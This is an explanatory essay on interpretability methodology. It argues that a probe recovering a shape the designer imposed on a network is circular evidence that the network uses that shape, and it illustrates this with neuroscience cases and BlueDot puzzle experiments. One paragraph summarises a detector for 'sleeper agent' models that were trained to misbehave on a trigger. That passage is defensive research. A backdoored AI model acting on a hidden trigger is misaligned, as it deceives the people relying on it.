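# Circular evidence when probing a structure the designer imposed on a neural network

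## Activations, probes and the ways a designer can impose a structure

Researchers studying how a neural network works often look for recognisable patterns in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They might find a direction that tracks whether a sentence mentions food, or a ring on which the months of the year lie in order. Many such patterns arise in training without anyone designing them. But a designer can also train or build a network so that it contains a chosen pattern, and a researcher who then finds that pattern may have learned only that the designer succeeded. The finding is circular evidence when someone uses it to support a larger claim, such as that the network computes with the ring, even though the same procedure would almost surely have found the ring if the claim were false.

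The error is easy to make because the usual tools use only activations and, in most cases, labels. They use no information about how the weights were produced, so a ring that the designer imposed can look exactly like one that nobody imposed.

### Activations as points in space

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on a new list. The new list is the layer's activation for that input. If the layer has 64 outputs, each input yields 64 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space. Distance and direction work in this space as they do on paper. A thousand input sentences give a thousand points, and one can study what the layer represents by studying how those points are arranged.

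A feature here means a property of the input, such as "mentions a country", that activations may carry information about. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The looser sense is safer here because a probing study usually has not yet established the causal role that their definition requires.

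Much of the field assumes that features correspond to directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it in their survey, a concept has a fixed direction φ in activation space. The projection of an activation onto φ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ shifts the network's behaviour to match. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every concept, and a weak version, which covers only some. Barez and colleagues take the success of linear probes as evidence for the weak version, list many counterexamples to the strong one, and end by treating the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

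### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a separate model that a researcher trains to predict a feature from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) formally defines a probe as the best mapping between activations X and target features Y that supervised training can find within an allowed family of functions. The system produces X in response to some stimuli, while Y is defined independently of the system. Neuroscientists were using this method on brain activity in the early 2000s, and several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016.

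When a designer uses the labels Y to shape X and then trains the probe on the same Y, the condition of independence no longer clearly holds.

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b for an activation x and classifies it as positive when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. When activations have two coordinates, the probe's boundary is a straight line. Suppose four sentences that mention a country have activations (1, −6), (1, −2), (1, 2) and (1, 6), and four that do not have activations (−1, −6), (−1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, 6). The vertical line through zero separates the two groups, so a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies all eight sentences correctly.

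If the country sentences instead lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the others at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), one class surrounds the other. No straight line separates them, because any line with all the inner points on one side has some outer points on that side too. The information is still present, because every country sentence lies at distance 1 from the centre and every other sentence at distance 3. A nonlinear probe can easily separate the classes, whether it is a small neural network or a linear probe that also receives the squares of the two coordinates.

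A more flexible probe can compute a property that the network itself has not computed. Anything a researcher can decode from a late layer can also be decoded, by some mapping, from the earlier layers that feed it. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could extract an object's identity from the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, to approximate what the next stage of processing could read. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the approximation is imperfect, since most steps between the layers of a language network are nonlinear.

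They argue that when a researcher wants to know the form of a representation, the allowed form of the mapping is the hypothesis. A linear probe that succeeds on a highly nonlinear network is interesting because the design didn't require such a simple structure. Structure that arises in training without being specified in the design is called emergent. The reasoning fails when the designer imposed the structure that the probe finds.

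### AUC

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much larger than the other. If nine sentences in ten mention no country, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. Many studies report AUC (also written AUROC) instead. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means that the score separates the classes well but ranks them in reverse order.

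The score w·x from the first example has an AUC of 1. In the second example, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5. Both classes are symmetric about the centre, so each pair of a positive p and a negative n has a mirror pair, −p and −n. A linear score ranks the two pairs in opposite order, so correct and incorrect rankings cancel. A linear classifier can still get six of the eight points right, because a slanted line can cut off two of the outer points. Scoring by squared distance from the centre gives an AUC of 0, since every negative scores above every positive. Negating this score gives an AUC of 1.

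A high AUROC shows that the information is present, and sometimes that is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector used a single direction, calculated as the average activation on prompts where the model answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, minus the average where it answers no. Projecting activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector works well for detecting triggered inputs, but it does not explain the mechanism.

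### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Let m be the mean of the n points xᵢ, and let C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ be their covariance matrix. The first component is the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀCu, and the full set of components is the eigenvectors of C in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Plotting the first two components gives a two-dimensional view of 64-dimensional data. Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

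However, the direction with the most variance may not be the relevant one. In the first example above, the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 20 along the second. The first principal component therefore carries 95 per cent of the variance but no information about countries, because the two classes coincide when the points are projected onto it. In the second example, the variance is 2.5 in every direction, so PCA does not single out any direction.

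### Ways to impose a structure

An imposed structure is a form of representation that the designer's loss, architecture, weights or labels push the network towards. The most rigid way to impose one is to build it into the architecture. Suppose a designer reserves two of a layer's 64 coordinates for the country feature and calls the other 62 the complement. If the network computes a and b for the reserved pair, the designer can insert a fixed step that divides both by √(a² + b²). Every point then lies on a circle of radius 1 whatever the weights, so a plot of the pair will show points on a circle even for an untrained network. If later layers receive only the reserved coordinates, the pair forms a bottleneck, and all the information has to pass through the circle.

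Training offers a softer route. It works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and a designer can add a term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖zᵢ − t(yᵢ)‖²

Here zᵢ is the reserved coordinates of example i, t(yᵢ) is the position the designer chose for its label yᵢ, and λ is the strength of the pull. A looser version fixes only the distance from the centre and leaves the angle free. In both versions, other training pressures can outweigh the term. Pereverzev (2026), in *One axis and two features*, tried to pull the positive examples of a feature into two disks while a competing loss worked against any linear readout, but got a single blurry cloud.

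That competing loss also imposes a property, since it pushes the network to make the feature unreadable to a linear probe. The probe trains alongside the network and learns to read the feature, with a gradient reversal layer between the two. This layer leaves the activations unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it flips the sign of the learning signal sent back to the network, so the network's updates work against the probe instead of helping it. When Pereverzev used this pressure without prescribing any shape, the positive examples settled into two separate clumps with the negatives in a band between them. A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.519 and a nonlinear one 0.974. The designer had imposed the linear unreadability, but the two clumps emerged in training. A representation can therefore be imposed in one respect and emergent in another, so it helps to ask which respect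 a claim concerns.

A label often doesn't determine where on the shape an activation should go. For example, "mentions a country" doesn't specify a sentence's position along a helix. The designer can then match whole distributions with a simple form of optimal transport. This means sampling one target point from the shape for each activation in a batch, pairing targets and activations one to one so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, and penalising that total. Suppose the targets are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and both activations are at (1, 0). A loss that measures only distance to the shape is zero because both activations lie on it, but the matching loss is 4 because one activation must be paired with (−1, 0). If the designer matches positives and negatives separately, each class spreads over its own part of the shape without anyone having to choose a position for each sentence.

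A designer can also set the weights by hand instead of training the network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the outputs of two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. A linear probe can then read how far x is from zero, and the designer knows exactly how the network computes that distance. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, from the trading firm Jane Street, describes a much larger designed network, published as a puzzle with all its weights, that output 0 for almost every input.

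### Why designers do it, and why geometry matters in 2026

Much of the current interest comes from structure that no designer imposed. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases in which language models represent days and months on loops and historical years along smooth curves. The essay argues that nearby months appear in similar contexts, so a network that learns the statistics of text also learns the cycle.

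Goodfire also ran a small demonstration with a model that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's activations formed a string ordered by the car's position. Moving an activation along the string moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the string garbled the image or made the car jump. Goodfire has also built tools that search for such multidimensional shapes automatically.

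If following the curve gives better control, a designer has reason to choose the curve in advance. Designers may also impose a structure to make a network easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers trained with nearly all weights forced to zero. This left much smaller circuits for a person to trace, but the models performed somewhat worse and required much more computing.

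Designers also build networks with known mechanisms to test tools meant to find hidden ones. Researchers often give language models known odd properties by finetuning them, which means training a finished model further on narrow material. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves strong biases in the activations, which simple tools can use to identify what the material was about. A tool may therefore pass such a test because of the biases that finetuning left.

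### The BlueDot puzzle

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, covers both situations. It gives entrants a network that somebody else made and invites them to make a stranger one. The supplied network uses a ready-made sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then predicts eight yes/no features: whether the text contains a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. The answers are independent, so "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food. The network gets each feature right more than 95 per cent of the time.

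In the network used for BlueDot's competition, one hidden layer has 64 coordinates after the ReLU. Seven of the eight features lie along straight directions in that layer, but country does not. Pereverzev measured an AUC of 0.487 for country with a linear probe and 0.987 with a nonlinear one. BlueDot asked entrants to identify the odd feature, describe its geometry, show the analysis that convinced them, and train their own network with a more interesting representation. About 150 entries were correct, and first prize was $1,000.

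BlueDot does not explain how country got its odd geometry, and writes only that it "trained a model" on short texts to predict the eight features at once. It mentions no special loss, no adversary and no reserved coordinates, and none of the posts that its blog lists from April to November 2026 deals with the puzzle. Pereverzev asserts that the training was of the usual kind and that the odd geometry arose because the network ran short of free directions. That is hard to believe, because the layer has 64 coordinates and only eight features to store. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS* (2026) more carefully limits its claim to how the representation changes from layer to layer, and does not cover how the weights were trained to produce it. The other seven features came out straight, which suggests that BlueDot shaped country deliberately, especially since this is a puzzle. But without the training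 code, nobody outside BlueDot can be sure that it imposed the geometry.

The third task doesn't raise this doubt, because the entrants designed the structure themselves. One entrant chose a sphere and then a helix. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS* reserved two coordinates in the change from one layer to the next, and trained the network to put texts with positive sentiment on a circle of radius 1 and all other texts at its centre. Its plot of those two coordinates shows the expected ring.

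## When recovering a structure is evidence and when it is circular

The ring in that last entry is good evidence that the training worked, but it gives almost no support to the claim that the network uses the circle to classify sentiment. The same loss could have produced the same ring in a network whose later layers did not use it. Because one plot can be good evidence for one claim and circular evidence for another, a definition of circular evidence has to mention the claim as well as the result.

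### The definition

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls an analysis circular if it accepts a model on the basis of a test that almost always accepts that model. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes valid tests of claims that are almost always true. For example, a clinic that gives pregnancy tests only to women in their ninth month will get a positive result almost every time. The problem arises when the test would have come out positive even if the claim had been false.

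The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this condition. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis H only if H agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A test is severe to the extent that it meets the second condition. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) uses the name "Bad Evidence, No Test" for cases where researchers have done little or nothing to rule out flaws in a claim. Rubinov counts circular analyses among these cases.

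The definition needed here adds Mayo's condition to Rubinov's definition. A result R is circular evidence for a claim C when someone offers R in support of C, but the procedure would almost surely have produced R even if C were false, so Pr(R | not C) is close to 1. This probability must account for everything known about how the designer made the network, including the loss.

It also limits how much the result can be worth. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, is:

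odds of C after R = odds of C before R × Pr(R | C) / Pr(R | not C)

Since Pr(R | C) cannot exceed 1, the odds of C can grow by a factor of at most 1 / Pr(R | not C). If the procedure would give the result 97 per cent of the time when the claim is false, the odds can rise by at most about 3 per cent. At 50 per cent they can at most double, and at 5 per cent they can grow at most twentyfold. There is no sharp line where "almost surely" begins, and a result that would appear half the time even if the claim were false falls between circular evidence and the result of a severe test.

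Circular evidence differs from a circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises. A claim supported by circular evidence may still be true. A network with an imposed ring may well use the ring, but the plot isn't a good reason to believe it does.

### Double dipping, or circular analysis of noise

Rubinov divides circular analyses into those of noise and those of knowledge. The noise kind is much better known, usually as "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe it as recycling, in which researchers use a set of data to decide what to test and then test it on the same data. In their example, a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then group the neurons by how active they were before the manipulation and find a significant difference between the groups. Chance alone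 can produce this difference, because some of the quiet neurons were quiet only by luck during the first measurement and would have fired more in the second even without the manipulation.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how large the distortion can get in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They had brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The aim was to use activity in one brain region to decode the object's category and which judgement the person was making. They first used all the scanning runs to select the voxels (the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain) that responded differently to any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It decoded both category and task with more than 90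 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results.

Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not keep the test data independent, because the choice of voxels had already used the even runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the faulty procedure had given accuracies above 90 per cent for both the task and the category. With the corrected procedure, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75 per cent and stayed significant, so only the category effect was real.

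Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result, and many distortions may be small.

Probing carries the same risk. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can always separate 100 points perfectly, even if both classes come from the same distribution. Likewise, a linear probe on a layer with 64 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 64 sentences, unless the points happen to be aligned in some special way. Perfect accuracy on the sentences used to train the probe is therefore no evidence that the layer carries the feature.

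### Circular analysis of knowledge

The other kind of circular analysis explains the same aspect of the data twice, once by something already known and again by a supposed discovery. Rubinov illustrates this with a picture of a male duck throwing back its head in courtship, which looks rather like a skvader, a type of winged hare. Someone who forgets that ducks do this may take the picture as evidence for skvaders. The mistake doesn't depend on bad luck with the data, because a second picture of the same duck would look just as much like a skvader.

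Rubinov explains the error using three models. A speculative model contains the new feature the researcher hopes to establish. A benchmark model contains all the important existing knowledge about the subject. A strawman model leaves out the facts that would explain the new feature. The analysis is circular when the researcher compares the speculative model only with the strawman, because that comparison almost always favours the new feature.

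A toy brain network shows the difference. Rubinov asks whether it has a "controllable core", a group of regions that need relatively little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 on this feature. Random networks with the same numbers of connections, but without the same clusters of regions, have a median score of 2.72, and 95 per cent of them fall between 2.62 and 2.88. The core looks highly significant compared with these networks. But random networks that match both the numbers of connections and the clusters have a median of 3.00, with a range of 2.87 to 3.12. The core is therefore about what one would expect from the numbers of connections and the clusters, which were already known.

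Rubinov judged that 56 per cent of the network neuroscience studies in a sample from ten journals contained at least one circular analysis of knowledge. This was one person's reading of the papers, and Rubinov did not try to estimate how much the error affected each paper's conclusions.

When a designer's loss imposes a ring on a network, the loss already explains why the ring is there. Suppose a researcher finds the ring in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and announces a discovery about how the network classifies sentiment. The comparison doesn't support that claim, because the untrained network was never trained with the loss. A proper benchmark would be a network trained with the same loss whose later layers cannot read the ring. If the ring is just as clear in that network, its clarity is no evidence that the original network uses it.

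### Why fresh data cures only one of them

Testing on fresh data fixes double dipping because the noise in a new sample is independent of the noise in the old one. A voxel that fluctuated with the task by chance in one set of runs has no tendency to do so in the next. Similarly, a probe that has only memorised the labels of 64 sentences will do no better than chance on new sentences.

An imposed ring doesn't arise by chance from the sample, because the weights produce it and every new text passes through the same weights. If the architecture forces the reserved pair onto a circle, new texts will land there too. If the designer used a loss term instead, new texts will land near the circle to the extent that the training generalised, as the designer intended.

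An AUC of 0.99 on new sentences therefore rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the ring. Testing the probe on a million more sentences would only make the AUC more precise. Retraining the network from a new random start with the same loss wouldn't settle the question either, because the loss would produce a ring again. Rubinov makes a similar point about neuroscience, where circular analyses of knowledge often yield findings that replicate. Replication is a good check on noise, but here it mostly confirms that the designer's method reliably produces a ring.

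To learn more, a researcher needs a test whose result would differ if the network did not use the ring. The obvious test is to change the ring while the network is running and see whether the network's answers change as predicted.

### The faulty argument

The inference from recovery to use has a simple form:

1. The designer trained the network so that its activations for positive texts form a ring.
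2. A probe or a plot finds the ring.
3. So the network computes with the ring.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a layer has three coordinates, a, b and c. For positive texts, a and b lie on a circle of radius 1 and c is 1. For all other texts, a and b are both 0 and c is −1. The network outputs 5c and classifies a text as positive when the output is above zero. A score based on a² + b² separates the two classes with an AUC of 1, and a plot of a against b shows a ring. But rotating, shrinking or deleting the ring would not change any of the network's outputs.

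The argument needs the further premise that if the network did not compute with the ring, the probe would probably not have found one. This is somewhat plausible for a structure that emerged in training, because training favors whatever helps with the task. There is no obvious reason for an elaborate structure to appear if the network doesn't use it, although by-products do occur. The premise is not plausible for an imposed structure, because the loss favors a ring whether or not anything uses it. Premise 1 therefore removes the best reason for moving from premise 2 to the conclusion, even though it appears to support that conclusion.

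The field's usual vocabulary makes the gap easy to miss. Rubinov uses the word "deepity" for a phrase with two meanings, one true but bland and the other profound but speculative. For example, "neural representation" can mean activity that correlates with sensory input, or an internal encoding of information about the outside world. "The network represents sentiment as a ring" is ambiguous in the same way. The plot establishes only the bland meaning, but it is easy to assume the speculative one as well.

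### What the same result can support

Besides the claim about use, a designer might offer a recovered ring as evidence that the training succeeded or that the probe works. These claims need separate treatment because the chance of recovering a ring if the claim were false is different for each one.

Recovering the ring is good evidence that training succeeded. If training had failed, the positive texts would probably have been somewhere else, and a sound probe would not have found the ring. This makes the test fairly severe. But if the architecture forces the points onto a circle, they form a ring whether or not training works, so a plot of the ring only confirms that the designer wrote the code correctly.

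It is hard to tell from a single success whether the probe works, because a defective probe that reported a ring in every network would also find the ring the designer knows is there. To rule this out, the designer has to run the probe on networks without a ring and check that it reports none. The designer also risks counting the result twice, by trusting the probe because it found the ring and believing in the ring because the probe found it. Avoiding this circularity requires an independent reason to believe either that the probe works or that the ring exists, such as a low shaping loss on new texts.

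Recovering the ring gives the least support to the claim that the network uses it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains more generally that probing relies on information, meaning that activity correlates with some state of the world, and not on use, meaning that the activity plays a role further along in the system. In Rubinov's example, the "lub-dub" of a heartbeat has an intricate structure and can predict physical exertion, and doctors can learn a lot from it, but it is a by-product of turbulent blood flow and does nothing to pump blood.

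Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues went further than probing. They trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could decode which tiles were on which squares. They then edited the activations so that the probe's output for a square changed from black to white, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. Chalmers considers this a stronger case that the network really has a model of the board. If the network had not been using the decoded pattern, the edit should have made no systematic difference to its moves.

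### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far apart these two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that a network uses its imposed ring. The training method is reliable, so a probe will find the ring with probability 0.98 if the network uses it and 0.97 if it does not. After the probe succeeds, Bayes' theorem gives:

Pr(used | found) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.97) = 0.196 / 0.972 ≈ 0.202

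The researcher now tries an intervention. For each positive text, she moves the reserved pair from the circle to its centre and predicts that the network will stop classifying the text as positive. Suppose the prediction comes true with probability 0.95 if the network uses the ring and 0.05 if it does not. Starting again from 0.2:

Pr(used | prediction came true) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

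The table adds two cases for comparison: an intervention that fails, and a probe that finds a ring which nobody imposed.

| Result | Chance if used | Chance if not used | Belief in use, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds an imposed ring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.202 |
| Probe finds a ring nobody imposed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Intervention has the predicted effect | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
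| Intervention lacks the predicted effect | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.013 |

The two probe results might come from the same probe and produce identical plots, but they differ in value as evidence because a ring that nobody imposed is less likely to be there if it does nothing. How much less likely is hard to say, and the 0.30 is only an illustrative guess.

Repeating the probe on more networks adds little evidence. Suppose the researcher trains many networks by the same method, and either all of them use the ring or none do. Even if each probe result counted as independent evidence, she would need about 287 successes in a row to match the single successful intervention.

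A high starting probability can hide how little evidence a successful probe adds. A designer who was already 90 per cent sure that the network uses the ring will be only 90.1 per cent sure after the probe succeeds. Mayo makes this point when she writes that a claim can be probable and still be "terribly tested" by the data.

Mayo would not measure severity this way. The ratio between the two chances in each row is a Bayes factor, about 1.01 for the imposed ring and 19 for the successful intervention, and she has two objections to relying on such ratios. One is that they ignore how the researcher arrived at the result. Suppose a researcher tried twenty different edits and reported only one that worked. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of working on a network that doesn't use the ring, at least one would work about 64 per cent of the time. The reported success should then raise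 the researcher's belief from 0.2 to only about 0.28. A Bayesian can account for this by including the whole search in the calculation, but someone who looks only at the reported edit will get 0.83.

Her other objection is that a Bayes factor may compare a claim with a rival that leaves out most of the alternatives. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor, but it hardly tests the figure of 90 per cent. In the worked example, "used" and "not used" cover every possibility, but "not used" includes many different situations. The edit might damage another part of the activation that the network relies on, or push the network into a state so unusual that its answers become erratic. If this happens often, 0.05 is too low, and the intervention is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

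### Two objections

Recovering an imposed structure is evidence that training succeeded, because training can fail. Pereverzev, for example, aimed for two disks and got a blurry cloud. Suppose a designer trains a network to form a ring and expects success with probability 0.7, and a probe finds the ring 98 per cent of the time if it is there and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. A positive result raises the probability that training succeeded from 0.7 to about 0.98.

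Finding the ring is much weaker evidence that the network uses it. Suppose, with the same numbers, that two in seven of the networks that have the ring use it. A network without the ring cannot use it, so the starting probability of use is 0.2, as before, and finding the ring raises it to about 0.28. That is a bigger increase than in the worked example, but all of it comes from learning that the ring exists. More probes can't raise the probability above two in seven, or about 0.286, because a probe can't distinguish the networks that use their ring from those that don't. In practice, the designer has usually learned that the ring exists before running the probe, by watching the shaping loss fall. And a designer who keeps adjusting the loss until a ring appears, and then publishes that network, has made it almost certain that a probe will find one. So the objection is right about training,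 and the probe's result is evidence of use only because it rules out networks that have no ring to use.

Researchers can choose a question without settling its answer, even though all probing depends on theory. They always choose which feature to look for, who labels the examples and what kind of probe to train, and the other objection is that an imposed structure is therefore perhaps no worse than any other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recall Immanuel Kant's remark that reason, in science, forces nature to answer specific questions, and add that circular analysis forces specific answers as well. In their own corrected experiment, they chose two questions in advance, one about the category of the object and one about the task, and got a positive answer to one and a negative answer to the other from the scans.

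In ordinary probing, the choice of labels only determines what would count as a structure such as a ring. When a designer imposes a ring, the loss uses the labels to change the weights, which creates the ring that the probe later measures.

The objection is partly right, because circularity is a matter of degree and designers aren't its only cause. None of the brains in Rubinov's survey had a designer, and a flexible enough probe can find almost any labelling in almost any network if it has few enough examples to fit. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on how likely the result would have been if the claim were false. Imposing the structure is unusually effective at making that probability high, and the probe's output doesn't show that this has happened.

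## A structure can be readable and unused: the sphere and helix experiments

The worked example used invented probabilities, but one entry in BlueDot's competition contains a real case of the same kind. A probe finds the shape imposed on one network in that entry almost perfectly, but the network's answers hardly depend on that shape.

The entry is almost certainly by Phu Gia Hoang, a research associate at the Technical University of Darmstadt who works on the interpretability of language models. Its author reports receiving an honourable mention and congratulates five other prize-winners by name, and Hoang is the only remaining person on BlueDot's list of winners.

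Hoang kept the puzzle's basic design and chose a shape for the country feature before training began, aiming for a network that used the shape. After each change to the training, Hoang measured whether the shape had formed and whether the country output depended on it. In the first three stages, the output did not depend on the shape.

### The two shapes

Hoang reserved three of the 64 coordinates in the second hidden layer for country, leaving the other 61 as the complement. A sphere and a helix each need at least three dimensions. The later layers receive all 64 coordinates, so information about country can also reach them through the complement.

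The first shape is a sphere shell. Each target point has the form

p = r u

where u is a random direction in three dimensions and r is the distance from the centre. For texts that mention a country, r is close to a small radius r₊. For all other texts it is close to a larger radius r₋. The result is two concentric shells, and the direction u carries no information about country.

The second shape is a helix tube. A point k(t) moves along a coil as t increases, and n₁(t) and n₂(t) are two directions at right angles to the coil at that point. A target point is then

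p = k(t) + r (cos φ n₁(t) + sin φ n₂(t))

so r is now the distance from the coil and φ is the angle around it. Country texts again get the smaller radius. They lie close to the coil, and the other texts surround them, rather as insulation surrounds a wire. Hoang first tried a coil with three turns, but the later layers did not read it reliably, and the published version has one turn.

In both shapes, the class sets only the radius. If Hoang had put country texts at the north pole of a sphere and the rest at the south pole, a plane would have separated them, and the sphere would have added little to an ordinary linear direction.

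The architecture fixes part of each shape. The network computes three unconstrained numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into a point within the permitted shape. The weights still determine the radius and the position along the shape, so an untrained network doesn't automatically separate the classes.

### Measuring the shape and its use

To check the shape, Hoang used a geometry probe, which has no weights to train and so can't memorise labels. It computes a text's distance from the centre of the sphere, or from the coil, and gives a high score if that distance is closer to r₊ than to r₋.

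To check use, Hoang replaced the three reserved numbers and ran the rest of the network. The measure is the causal delta, the mean change in the country output when a positive code takes the place of a negative one and the complement stays fixed:

causal delta = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(g⁺ᵢ, cᵢ) − ℓ(g⁻ᵢ, cᵢ)]

Here cᵢ is the complement of text i, and g⁺ᵢ and g⁻ᵢ are points from the positive and negative parts of the target shape. The function ℓ is the country logit, the network's raw output, which equals the log odds of "country". A causal delta of d therefore means the typical replacement multiplies those odds by eᵈ. A delta of 0 means the replacement makes no difference on average, while a delta of 3 means it multiplies the odds by about 20.

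A causal delta near zero counts against the claim at issue, that the later layers read country from the radius. It doesn't prove that the three coordinates do nothing, because an average can hide effects that cancel. The later layers might, for example, respond to the direction of a point on the sphere.

### From a built-in shape to a nearly perfect one

| Stage | Geometry-probe AUC, sphere / helix | Causal delta, sphere / helix | Mean task AUC, sphere / helix |
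|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shape built in, task loss only | 0.2021 / 0.1182 | 0.0187 / 0.0357 | 0.9975 / 0.9963 |
| 2. Texts spread over the whole shape | 0.5585 / 0.3095 | 0.0206 / 0.0368 | 0.9974 / 0.9975 |
| 3. Each class matched to its own radius | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.0188 / 0.0389 | 0.9962 / 0.9949 |
| 4. Later layers trained to respond | 0.9997 / 0.9940 | 3.0845 / 1.8980 | 0.9799 / 0.9739 |
| 5. Further pressure on the complement | 0.9997 / 0.9927 | 3.5004 / 2.6884 | 0.9674 / 0.9576 |

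In the first stage, Hoang trained the network only on the eight-feature task, to see whether it could still do the task with the shape built in. It could, with an AUC for country above 0.999 in both versions. The causal deltas were close to zero, and the geometry probe scored only 0.20 for the sphere and 0.12 for the helix.

Hoang correctly takes those two scores as a sign that country did not yet follow the prescribed shape, but the radius already carried a good deal of information about country. Country texts tended to lie farther out than the others, the opposite of the plan, and the loss had not specified which class belonged on the inside. Negating the score to account for this reversal gives an AUC of 0.88 for the helix and 0.80 for the sphere. The later layers made almost no use of the information in the radius.

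Most of the texts also crowded into part of the shape. Hoang measured this by dividing the shape into sections and computing how evenly the texts filled them, where a score near 1 means an even spread. The sphere scored 0.80 and the helix 0.66. In the second stage Hoang therefore added an optimal-transport loss over the whole shape, regardless of class, and both scores rose above 0.99.

The geometry probe's AUC also rose, to 0.56 for the sphere and 0.31 for the helix, but the radius had become less informative. An AUC below 0.5 is as informative as the same distance above it. Measured that way, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.56 for the sphere and from 0.88 to 0.69 for the helix. The new loss spread the texts over both radii but didn't specify which texts belonged at which radius.

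The third stage gave each class its own targets. Hoang matched country texts to the inner part of the shape and the others to the outer part, and added two terms. One pulled each text towards the radius for its class. The other trained a score to be high near r₊ and low near r₋, which is essentially what the geometry probe measures. If that training succeeded at all, the probe was almost certain to succeed too.

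The probe scored 0.9998 for the sphere and 0.9996 for the helix. The causal delta was 0.0188 for the sphere and 0.0389 for the helix. The sphere's delta was 0.0187 in the first stage, so the probe went from a reversed ranking to a nearly perfect one while the effect on the network's answers changed by 0.0001. Replacing an ideal "no country" code with an ideal "country" code would typically move a prediction of 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent with the sphere and 51 per cent with the helix.

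The shape went unused because training did not push the later layers to use it. The losses that shape the reserved coordinates depend only on those coordinates, so they adjust only the weights that produce them. The weights after that layer learn from the task loss, which was already low because the complement also encoded country. A probe on the complement alone scored 0.9998 and 0.9996, about as well as the probe on the shape.

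This shows that a network may not use a structure that can be recovered from it. A designer who stopped at the third stage could have plotted two clean concentric shells and reported an AUC of 0.9998, but would have been wrong to say that the network classified countries by their distance from the centre.

### Training the later layers to respond

In the fourth stage, Hoang added losses that pushed the country output up when a positive code replaced the original and down when a negative code did. A further penalty discouraged changes to the other seven outputs. Hoang also trained the later layers separately to decode the shape while keeping the earlier layers fixed. From this stage on, training penalised linear readout of country, first from the whole layer and then from the complement as well.

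The causal delta rose to 3.08 for the sphere and 1.90 for the helix, so a replacement now typically multiplied the odds of "country" by about 22 and 7, respectively. The geometry probe scored 0.9998 on the network that barely used its sphere and 0.9997 on the network that used it, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish them.

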